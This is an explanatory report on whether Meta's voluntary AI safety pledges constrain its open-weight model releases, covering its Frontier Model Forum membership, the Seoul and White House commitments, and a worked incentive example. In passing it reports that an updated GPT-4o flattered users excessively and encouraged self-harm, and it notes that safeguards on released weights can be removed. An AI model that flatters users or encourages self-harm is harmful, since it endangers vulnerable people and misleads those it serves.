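# Meta's AI safety pledges and its open-weight releases

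## Open weights, Meta's models and what it takes for a pledge to bind

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, also develops large AI models, and from 2023 it built its reputation in AI by letting outsiders download them. In May 2024 it joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that works on the safety of the most advanced AI and was founded in 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. That same month it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary promises that the UK and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. In February 2025 it published its own framework and promised to hold back any model whose risk rose above set levels. Over the same years its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that companies should release advanced models openly so that a handful of firms would not control them.

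OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made similar promises, but they mostly sold access to their best models and kept them on computers they controlled. Meta gave out copies of its models, which affects what its promises could achieve.

### What a developer gives up with the weights

A language model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it further without asking the company that made it. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a free download is worth a good deal. The weights can also be surprisingly portable. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), two high-end desktop computers can together hold and run that model's 816 billion parameters (another word for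 weights).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, places the ways companies offer models on a scale of access. At one end, a company keeps a model entirely to itself. Further along, it lets people use the model through a chat application, or sells access through an API, which lets other firms' software send requests and receive answers. A model is closed if the public can reach it only in these ways. It is open-weight if anyone may download the weights, usually under a licence.

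"Open source" is a stricter term than "open weights", although Meta has generally called its downloadable models open source. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written a definition for AI. Users must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Meta released Llama, its main family of models until 2025, without the training code.

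A company can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. This asymmetry is central to the approach in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI. The company that runs a closed model can watch for abuse, cut off the account responsible, filter requests and answers, repair a fault for every user at once, or take the model down. Once people have their own copies, the developer can no longer do these things or see how the model is used. It can publish filters alongside the weights, but users can switch them off, and a repaired version helps only those who install it. Further training can also remove a model's safety behaviour, sometimes unintentionally.

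Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) recall in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, and outside testers then found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it also released in 2025, which has more than 3 million downloads a month. Hosting sites can delete a model's page, which is a real barrier to casual misuse according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a determined person can still find a copy that someone else has stored.

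Open release can still be the right choice. Researchers without a large company's budget can examine an open-weight model directly, a hospital can run one without sending patient records elsewhere, and speakers of small languages can adapt one that its maker never tuned for them. But even *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), a defence of openness by Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes its own weights, concedes that release is irreversible. The company proposes widening access in stages, starting for example with a monitored API, and only as far as the evidence supports at each stage.

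A company cannot fix or withdraw copies of a model's weights once they are in circulation, so its safety promise has to cover checks made before release. A company that keeps its model closed can promise to monitor and respond, because it will still be able to do so a year later.

### Meta's models, from Llama 1 to Muse Spark Open

Meta announced LLaMA, now usually called Llama 1, on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence covered only non-commercial research, and Meta would grant access case by case "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse". About a week later, on 3 March, someone posted on the web forum 4chan a file for downloading the model, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or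 closed A.I. research* that Meta said it would continue open research despite the leak.

Two US senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak, and Hawley's office published the letter under the title *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). They accepted that open access helps outsiders find faults, but said that Meta should have foreseen the spread of a model that it sent to researchers with so little protection, and that it had apparently done no meaningful risk assessment. They inferred the lack of assessment from how little Meta's published documents contained on the subject, and did not establish what Meta had done internally. They also asked whether Meta had any policy for deciding that a model should not be available to the public. Meta published a framework with conditions for withholding a model 20 months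 later.

In the meantime, Meta dropped the access restriction that had failed and, on 18 July 2023, released Llama 2 free for research and commercial use. In the announcement, Meta (2023) argued that openness was safer because many developers could test the models and fix problems together, and reported that it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to Llama 1.

Llama 2 was free to use, but with conditions. The *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* required any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask for a separate licence, which Meta could refuse. Fortune (2023) observed that this seemed to shut out a few social media rivals, such as Snapchat, which had 750 million users. The licence also barred users from improving any other large language model with Llama 2 or its output, and from using it for a list of purposes that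 included weapons development, malware and spam. Later versions, including the *Llama 3.2 Community License*, kept the user threshold.

The Open Source Initiative objected to Meta's "open source" label because of these clauses. Its *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* relies on two long-standing requirements for open-source licences, that they must not discriminate between users or restrict fields of use. The organisation did not object to Meta's wish to hold off competitors. A year later, in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it added that newer Llama licences also shut out people in the European Union.

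A developer that depends on subscriptions and API fees loses customers when it publishes its best model, but Meta makes its money from advertising. The DeepLearning.AI article *Meta Sparks A Price War* points out that this revenue can pay for training and running its models. Meta had also published React, a toolkit for building web pages, and PyTorch, a framework for building AI systems. Both became industry standards, and Meta cited them as proof that openness had benefited its business. On this reasoning, Meta mainly stood to lose an advantage over companies with an audience of comparable size, and the 700-million clause addressed that risk.

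The reasoning held as long as Meta was not selling the model itself, and that changed in 2026. After critics alleged that benchmark answers had contaminated Llama 4's training data, Meta reorganised its AI work. According to *Life After Llama*, another DeepLearning.AI article, in June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of the data company Scale AI and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. The new organisation released its first model, Muse Spark, as a closed model on 8 April 2026. Only selected partners could use its API, in a private preview, and Fortune (2026) noted that this made it even less accessible than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

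It partly did. On 10 August Meta released Muse Glimmer, a family of small models for laptops, and said it would open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Fortune (2026) reported both, along with a 6,500-word essay by Zuckerberg on American open-source AI. Muse Glimmer came under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source software licence with no user threshold or list of banned purposes (Hugging Face, 2026). Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October under its own, more restrictive licence. It kept the stronger Muse Wonder closed, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

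The table sets these releases beside Meta's pledges, with the short names for the pledges in quotation marks.

| Date | What Meta did | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2023 | Offered Llama 1 to approved researchers; it leaked on 3 March | Restricted release |
| 18 July 2023 | Released Llama 2 | Open-weight release |
| May 2024 | Joined the Frontier Model Forum | Pledge |
| May 2024 | Signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("Seoul commitments") | Pledge |
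| July 2024 | Released Llama 3.1 | Open-weight release |
| February 2025 | Published its Frontier AI Framework ("2025 Framework") | Pledge |
| April 2025 | Released Llama 4 | Open-weight release |
| July 2025 | Refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Pledge declined |
| 8 April 2026 | Launched Muse Spark | Closed release |
| April 2026 | Rewrote its framework as the Advanced AI Scaling Framework ("April 2026 Framework") | Pledge |
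| 10 August 2026 | Released Muse Glimmer and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 | Open-weight release and pledge |
| 15 October 2026 | Released Muse Spark Open, citing a "Superintelligence Scaling Framework" | Open-weight release |
| By 21 October 2026 | Launched Muse Wonder | Closed release |

### When a pledge binds

Dates alone cannot show whether a pledge influenced a release. A pledge binds a company if it requires a specific action, changes what the company does, and has consequences if the company breaks it. Four questions help to decide whether a given pledge binds.

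One test of whether a pledge binds is whether its text requires or forbids a definite act. "We will release models responsibly" fails because no release would clearly break it, whereas "We will not publish a model that scores above 60 on this test" passes. Even an exact pledge leaves the company plenty of room, though, if the company itself sets the threshold, runs the test and interprets the result.

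Did Meta comply? For a definite promise, public documents and release dates will often give the answer. For a vague one, compliance comes free.

The hardest question is whether Meta gave anything up, or did anything it would not otherwise have done, because of its pledges. Nobody can observe what Meta would have done without signing. Useful evidence would be a delayed or cancelled release, new spending on tests, or a change of practice soon after Meta signed. A practice is weaker evidence if Meta already followed it or had a commercial reason to adopt it.

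The Llama 2 licence is a contract. If a user breaks its terms, Meta can end the licence, the user must then delete the model, and the courts of California have jurisdiction over any dispute. Meta would still have to find the offender, which is hard with open weights. A voluntary safety promise usually names no court or penalty, so the only consequence of a breach may be bad publicity, unless a regulator has separate powers over the company. The senators hinted at such powers in 2023 when they reminded Zuckerberg that Meta was under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency.

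A company can keep a pledge without being bound by it. Suppose an invented developer, Northgate, earns $400 million a year from paid access to its closed model. If it published the weights, most customers would run the model themselves, and Northgate would earn only $50 million from support contracts. It pledges not to publish any model that scores above 60 on a test of knowledge useful for biological weapons, and agrees to a $1 billion fine if it does. Its next model scores 75. Northgate keeps the weights private and announces that it has honoured its pledge, but it had a financial reason to keep them private anyway.

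Northgate made a definite promise to keep the weights private, faced a severe penalty for breaking it, and kept it. But it would have kept them private anyway, because publishing them would have cost it $350 million a year.

Let *P* be what the developer gains by publishing the weights, *K* what it gains by keeping them private, and *c* what it would lose by breaking a pledge not to publish. Without the pledge, it publishes when *P* is greater than *K*. With the pledge, it publishes only when *P* is greater than *K* + *c*. The pledge therefore changes the decision only when *P* lies between *K* and *K* + *c*, meaning that the company wants to publish but would lose more from the breach than it would gain by publishing instead of keeping the weights private. Northgate's *P* is below *K*, so it would keep the weights private whatever the fine.

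Now suppose a rival gives away an equally good model and Northgate's income from paid access falls to $30 million, while publishing would still bring in $50 million from support contracts. Publishing would now earn $20 million more, so the same pledge starts to bind. If the only penalty for breaking it were embarrassment equivalent to a $5 million loss, Northgate would publish anyway.

When Meta gave its models away, withholding one to keep a promise would have gone against its usual practice, so doing it would have been fairly strong evidence that the promise mattered. By mid-2026 Meta was selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 and competing on price, so a decision to keep a model closed also had an ordinary commercial explanation.

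## Joining the Frontier Model Forum, May 2024

Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum almost ten months after four of its competitors founded it. In between, Meta helped start a separate group for companies and universities that favoured open development.

### The Forum and the AI Alliance

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, eight days after Meta released Llama 2. They promised in a joint announcement (Google's *Frontier Model Forum*) to support safety research, identify good practices for developing and releasing models, share knowledge with governments and academics, and help apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. Any organisation could join if it developed and deployed "frontier models", showed a strong commitment to their safety and was willing to contribute.

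The founders defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition would exclude nearly every company, because each time one developer took the lead, all the others would fall short. In practice, the definition left the founders a good deal of discretion. They gave no reason for Meta's absence, and it is unclear whether they left Meta out or Meta declined to join.

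Futurism noted Meta's absence but mainly criticized the Forum itself, which it judged "mostly symbolic" for the time being because no government could enforce its rules with fines, sanctions or prosecutions. In online discussions, some people who worried about catastrophic risks from AI took Meta's absence as a good sign about the Forum. They reasoned that membership must require giving up something Meta wanted to keep, such as publishing its weights. By the same reasoning, if Meta had joined without changing its approach, the Forum would have looked like a show.

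On 5 December 2023, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 founding members and collaborators, including the chipmakers AMD and Intel, NASA, the Linux Foundation, and universities in North America, Europe and Asia. The Alliance said at launch that it planned to build tests and a catalogue of vetted safety tools, encourage open models, support AI hardware, teach skills and inform policymakers. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that open development let more people benefit from AI, build products with it and work on its safety.

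TechTarget noted that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud business were missing from the Alliance. Anthropic was also absent, so the Alliance launched without any of the Forum's founders. Fortune (2023) described an industry split over openness and mentioned critics who thought "open" was becoming a marketing word. The Alliance promoted what Meta was already doing, so joining it required little change.

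### What Meta said when it joined

The Frontier Model Forum announced on 20 May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. Both had to show that they were developing or deploying frontier models and had a record of building safety measures into development.

In his statement for Meta, Clegg said the company had "long been committed" to "a safer and open AI ecosystem" and that the Forum would let it continue that work alongside others in the industry. He specifically mentioned identifying and sharing good practices to help keep Meta's products and models safe. He did not mention any limit on what Meta would release, and his use of the word "open" suggests he saw no conflict between membership and publishing weights.

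Meta may also have wanted influence over AI safety standards. The Forum planned to share its members' findings with the bodies that write those standards. If Meta had stayed out, companies that mostly sold closed models would have written that advice without it. This is a guess, since Clegg did not give it as a reason.

MediaPost's *Meta And Amazon Join Frontier Model Forum For AI Safety* reported that critics found the Forum's goals short on specifics. It added that the group's commitments sidestepped stricter rules in bills before Congress, including one on assessing AI's biosecurity risks.

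### What a member must do

The Frontier Model Forum groups its entry requirements under three headings: frontier capability, a record on safety, and willingness to contribute. The wording below comes from its *Membership* page as of June 2025, a year after Meta joined.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must give evidence that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum has loosened its 2023 definition of a frontier model. The Forum's *Our mission* now defines one as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. A model released in October 2026 therefore has to beat the models already in wide use in October 2025, but can trail newer ones.

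This gives a company that is behind the leaders plenty of room to join. When Meta launched Muse Wonder in October 2026, more than two years after becoming a member, Zuckerberg wrote that it "brings us to the frontier", as The Straits Times' *Meta says its new AI models on par with OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported. That implies he did not think Meta's earlier models had reached the frontier.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and publish their guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. They must also show that they support safety research, including third-party evaluations and independent studies of AI's effects on society, and that they assess models throughout their lifecycle, through processes that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment".

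That last requirement comes closest to a rule about release, but it requires only that the company be able to hold a model back, and sets no level of risk at which it must. A company could qualify even if its reviewers had approved every model so far, by showing that they had the authority to refuse.

Meta can delay the release of an open-weight model but cannot suspend the model afterward. The criteria do not distinguish between open and closed models, so an open-weight developer can presumably satisfy them with a review that cannot affect the model after release.

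When Meta joined, it had not yet published a framework with conditions for withholding a model. It published one nine months later to fulfil a promise it had made in Seoul, not one made to the Forum.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum commit to joining its workshops and activities and to funding its safety work for at least three years. If Meta's three years began when it joined, they run until May 2027, so its continued membership in 2026 is weak evidence of enthusiasm. The size of the fees is not public. The Forum has allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations since its founding, a tiny fraction of what Meta paid for its stake in Scale AI.

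The membership criteria do not specify who assesses an applicant's evidence. An operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees the Forum, and the companies' fees fund it. Existing members therefore probably judge applicants, which would give Meta a say in who joins next. In 2023 the founders planned an advisory board of people with varied backgrounds and perspectives, but the Forum's current governance summary mentions only the executive director and the operating board.

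Neither the criteria nor that summary describes a way to remove a member or to check whether a member still qualifies. The Forum's charter may contain such rules, but if so, they have not led to any announced removal.

The Forum's membership criteria also contain nothing about releasing weights, so a company can be a member whether it publishes all its models or none. Hopeful observers in 2023 had assumed that the Forum would demand some sacrifice from Meta, but it did not require Meta to limit its open-weight releases. Meta released Llama 3.1 two months after joining. Publishing a model does not breach the membership terms, so the Forum has no grounds to punish Meta for it.

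### The Forum's guidance and Meta's share in it

The Frontier Model Forum mostly produces guidance. As of September 2026, its *Publications* list contained 18 issue briefs and five technical reports, and all but two of the briefs came out after Meta joined. They cover subjects such as safety tests before release, biological misuse, cyber risk and the security of AI agents. None of the 23 titles mentions open weights.

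Meta's contribution to this work is hard to determine because the Forum generally attributes its guidance to discussions among its member firms and outside experts, without recording which firm contributed what. An open-weight developer can use the advice on testing, because it tests its models before release as a closed developer does, but it gets less from advice on monitoring or restricting users.

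In June 2025, the Frontier Model Forum published a technical report comparing its members' safety frameworks, including Meta's. The report distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An enabling capability threshold marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible without further safeguards. An acceptable deployment threshold determines whether the company can release the model once it has added those safeguards. The report takes one example of an enabling capability from Meta's framework, "PhD level proficiency in biology" in a scenario about biological weapons. It also uses Meta as its example of a company that assesses risk according to how it plans to release a model, with open weights as one option.

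That approach should lead to stricter decisions for open models, because Meta can rely on fewer safeguards for them. The result also depends on what the company compares its model with. Some developers measure risk against a fixed point in the past, while others measure only what their model adds to the tools already available. The Forum warns that the second method can cause "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little risk, so no single release looks dangerous even though the total keeps rising.

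Open weights make this problem worse because nobody can recall a released model, so the baseline never falls back. Suppose a company publishes a model that helps a novice with 20 per cent of the steps in a dangerous procedure, then models that help with 30 and 40 per cent. Each later model adds only ten percentage points to what is already available, but the last adds 40 compared with the world before the first release.

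The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that members had largely agreed on one threshold for biological risk, which a model crosses if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them. Crossing it is a reason for further assessment or stronger safeguards, but does not determine whether a company may release the model. The members had not agreed on how much help counts as "significant", so each company still had to use its own judgement.

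An appendix reproduces some of Meta's thresholds next to those of the other five members. A note groups Meta with Amazon as companies that compare a model with the research and tools available now. Anthropic used the online resources of 2023 as its baseline, and OpenAI used the tools of 2021. The Forum acknowledged that a fixed year keeps the baseline from shifting, but thought it might become too rigid over time. An open-weight developer can use the shared threshold directly, as long as it applies it before publishing a model's weights.

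### The agreement to share information

In March 2025 all the member firms signed an agreement to share information about risks particular to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

- Vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to bypass its safeguards.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it.
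- Capabilities of concern, such as helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

Sharing is voluntary and, under the original terms, confined to members. The Forum has published only a summary of the agreement, but a member that keeps a discovery to itself presumably breaks no rule. Briefings to governments work similarly. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) described them as exchanges that a developer may choose to start, for example after finding a new capability in its own tests.

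In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under the agreement. They had also developed guidance on prompts that can serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and the Forum planned a trial with AI companies outside its membership. The report did not name the companies that had shared anything, so it is public that Meta signed the agreement but not what it has contributed.

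How useful shared information is to Meta depends on its kind. If another member reports a jailbreak that also works on a Llama model, Meta can train the next version to resist it but cannot repair the copies already in use. Warnings about unauthorised access matter little for a model that anyone may download. Warnings about dangerous capabilities are more valuable, because Meta can act on them before it releases a model. If a competitor finds that models of a certain strength help people make weapons, Meta can hold back a model of similar strength.

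Meta could also offer something in return. Outsiders can examine its open models far more closely than closed ones, and the faults they find might help other developers. Meta has also run a closed model, Muse Spark, since April 2026, so information about jailbreaks and intruders is as useful to Meta as it is to OpenAI or Google.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer can have a large "teacher" model answer many questions and then train a smaller, cheaper "student" on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models.

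Other members of the Forum objected to competitors distilling their models without permission. The Forum set out its position in a February 2026 brief, *Adversarial Distillation*. The brief counts distillation as authorised if it happens within a company or if an open-source model's permissive licence allows it. Adversarial distillation usually relies on covert or indirect access and often breaks the developer's terms of use. The Forum's safety argument is that the student model can gain the teacher model's abilities without its safeguards.

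According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), the three Forum members were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to extract results from their models. Bloomberg relied on people familiar with the matter, and the article's opening did not name Meta as a participant.

In June 2026 Chris Meserole told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that distillation made cyber threats worse. He said foreign rivals could use it to speed up their own AI development, and if they released the resulting models openly, malicious actors of all kinds could use them without worrying about safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He was criticising the open release of models built by unauthorised copying, but his point about safeguards also applies to Meta's open models.

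The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole did not back specific legislation. But he asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. Individual members could lobby for themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

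Zuckerberg took the other side on 10 August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He defended the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and argued that open-source AI depends on models learning from one another. He wrote that American developers already faced more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and that the United States could not lead if it restricted itself further. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) noted that the Trump administration had by then promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distilled American models.

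Zuckerberg and the Forum both accept distillation from an open model whose licence permits it. They differ over closed models whose owners forbid it, because Zuckerberg's principle would, on its face, allow distillation from any model whose answers people can see. He did not say whether a developer's terms of use should limit this. He also did not address the worry that safeguards fail to carry over to the distilled model, since he was arguing mainly about competition.

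Commercial interests probably explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI and Anthropic have commercial as well as safety reasons to object, because the owner of a closed model loses customers if a competitor can copy it cheaply. Meta had less to lose from copying while it was giving its models away, and as a company trying to catch up, it could gain by learning from stronger ones. It had earlier been stricter about its own models, banning such copying in the Llama 2 licence. Meta launched Muse Wonder two months after the essay and kept it closed, which gives it a similar reason to want protection again.

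The disagreement had no visible effect on Meta's membership. Meserole had named Meta among the Forum's six members in June. By September 2026, the Forum's list of publications and news showed no reply to Zuckerberg and no change in membership since Amazon and Meta joined.

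## Signing the Seoul commitments, May 2024

On 21 May 2024, a day after the Frontier Model Forum announced that Meta was joining, the UK and South Korean governments announced that Meta and 15 other companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Unlike the Forum's membership terms, the commitments include a promise to withhold a model that is too dangerous and set a deadline for each company to publish its rules for doing so. Meta had made some similar promises to the White House ten months earlier.

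### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023, three days after releasing Llama 2, Meta joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI in making eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous behaviour. They also promised to share information about risks, protect model weights, encourage outsiders to report faults, help users recognise AI-generated images and sound, and report what their models could and could not do. Finally, they promised to research risks to society and to use AI on problems such as cancer.

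The commitment on weights in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) covers "proprietary and unreleased model weights". Companies had to limit access to staff who needed it, watch for insiders who might steal the weights, and store them securely to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". That term would cover a leak but not a release the company chose to make. The accompanying fact sheet, reproduced in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), adds that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Meta therefore had to consider security before publishing a model, but the commitment set no level of risk at which it had to withhold one.

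The commitment to protect unreleased weights still applied to Meta's open-weight models until Meta published them. Meta has good reason to guard a model's weights before release, because a thief could take a version that has not yet had its safety training. Meta might also decide after testing not to publish the model at all.

The commitment was also narrow in scope. Where the text mentioned particular models, it applied only to those more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4. Ee and O'Brien noted this explicit focus on frontier models in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. An open model weaker than GPT-4 could therefore fall outside the commitment, however many people downloaded it. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. It is unclear whether the new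 wording also applied to Meta.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 signatories on what each had published about itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

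Meta met 20 of the 30 indicators, or 66.7 per cent, tying with Amazon for fifth place. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13.3 per cent. The average was 53.3 per cent.

Meta scored zero on weight security. The researchers found no published account of how it protected Llama's weights, only a stated intention to set up a programme to detect insider threats. Nine or ten of the other 15 companies also scored zero. The paper gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another, which is why it reports two averages for this commitment, 17 and 22.9 per cent. Meta's zero means that outsiders could not tell whether it had kept this promise, not that it had no security. The companies never promised to publish their security arrangements and had good reasons to keep some of them private.

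Meta earned two of its 20 points by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. Wang and colleagues gave Forum members one point for sharing information with other companies and another for belonging to a body that shares information about risks, although it is not public what Meta has shared. Without those two points, Meta would have scored 60 per cent. The Forum's six members took the top six places, averaging 74.4 per cent against 40.7 per cent for the other companies, and the two points account for at most about seven percentage points of that gap.

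A high score may also reflect what a company was doing before it signed. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. The researchers suspected that the commitments suited the first group's existing business practices better. They recommended that signatories report what they had done to meet each commitment, so the public could see whether signing had changed anything.

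### What the Seoul commitments require of an open-weight developer

The Seoul commitments repeat the White House list almost item by item, including the phrase about unreleased weights, and add eight numbered paragraphs on severe risks. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), applies only to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. A company behind its competitors could therefore argue that the commitments did not yet cover its models.

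Paragraph I requires companies to assess risk across a model's lifecycle, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They must consider foreseeable misuse and how well their safeguards work. Meta can do this before it publishes a model, but it has more to check than a closed developer because people can foreseeably remove the safeguards from an open model. After publication, Meta can still test the model, examine altered versions that others post and read reports of abuse, but its assessments will miss misuse of private copies.

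Paragraph II requires companies to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They must explain how they chose the thresholds, give specific examples, take advice from trusted parties such as their home governments, and check whether a model has crossed a threshold or is getting close. Meta can write the thresholds and run the first checks before release, just as a closed developer can. The difficulty arises if someone later finds a way to draw much more capability out of a published model, and it crosses a threshold it was below at release.

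Under paragraph III, a company must explain how it will choose and apply safeguards, such as changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights, to keep risk within its thresholds. Meta can meet this requirement before release by removing dangerous material from the training data, training the model to refuse harmful requests and securing the weights until launch. Once the weights are public, the security controls no longer protect them, and users may be able to undo the refusal training.

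Under Paragraph IV, a company must decide in advance what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue developing or deploying the model only if it judges that the risk remaining after safeguards is below that threshold. If no safeguards can achieve this, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

This rule can allow a closed release of a model but forbid an open one. For example, a company might rate a model's risk at 50 on its own scale and set its threshold at 30. On the company's own servers, filters and account checks reduce the risk to 20, so it can sell access. If it published the weights, users could switch off the filters and the risk would return to 50, so it cannot publish them.

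Meta can comply with paragraph IV only before it releases a model's weights, by keeping a dangerous model closed or abandoning it. If the danger becomes apparent after release, Meta can stop working on the next version, but people will continue to run the released one. The commitments make no exception for open weights and do not address this situation.

Paragraph V is the hardest for Meta to keep. It requires companies to monitor whether their safeguards are adequate and to add more "as needed" so that risk stays below the thresholds. Meta cannot add safeguards to copies of a model that other people hold, so it cannot fully keep this promise for models it has already published, though it can apply what it learns to later ones.

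The other paragraphs concern how companies run themselves and what they disclose, and Meta can comply with them whether its models are open or closed. Companies must assign staff and resources to the work, report publicly on how they are carrying it out, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part, so a company can comply by explaining that none do. Companies may also withhold information that would increase risk. This gives an open-weight developer more reasons to stay silent, because anyone with a copy of a published model could exploit a weakness that Meta described, whereas OpenAI can fix a closed model before describing its weakness. Companies should still share such details with trusted parties, including their governments.

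Each company that signed had to publish a safety framework on severe risks by the next AI summit, in France. A company could change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

### What the text leaves out

The commitments set no common threshold, so two companies could test identical models and reach opposite decisions about release without either breaking its word. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the governments in Seoul aimed to develop proposals on severe-risk thresholds with companies, academics and civil society before the French summit. But a comparison of 12 frameworks by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, showed that companies were still using their own definitions in December 2025.

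Nobody has the job of checking whether companies comply with the Seoul commitments. Companies should consider the results of outside tests "as appropriate", but they judge the risk themselves. At the UK's Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers had agreed to let government testers examine their models before deployment. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four had not yet done so. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible UK department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

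The US government later arranged reviews of new models before launch, but these may not cover Meta's open releases. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), citing sources familiar with the process, reported that the reviews appeared to leave out open-weight models.

The Seoul text also sets no penalty for breaking the commitments, such as a fine or removal as a signatory, and it designates no court to hear complaints. A company that breaks its promise risks criticism, and perhaps less trust from governments the next time it wants something from them.

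### Who published a framework

The original signatories were nine American companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI) and Cohere, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu AI. The British authorities added more organisations on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). This brought the total to 20.

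The deadline was 10 February. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, graded the 16 original signatories and found that ten of them, including Meta, had not met every part of the commitment. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* by the ITU (2025), the UN's telecommunications agency, the Midas Project's tracker showed that six companies had fully complied, four had partly complied and six had fallen short.

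Meta had published its framework shortly before the deadline, so it was presumably among the four companies that had partly complied. The Midas Project did not specify in its announcement what Meta had missed, but it complained that risk thresholds were vague and incomplete at every company, including those with better grades. The grades are a campaigning group's judgement, though anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

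By December 2025 the number of signatories with a published policy had risen to 12 of the 20, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten were among the original 16 signatories, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

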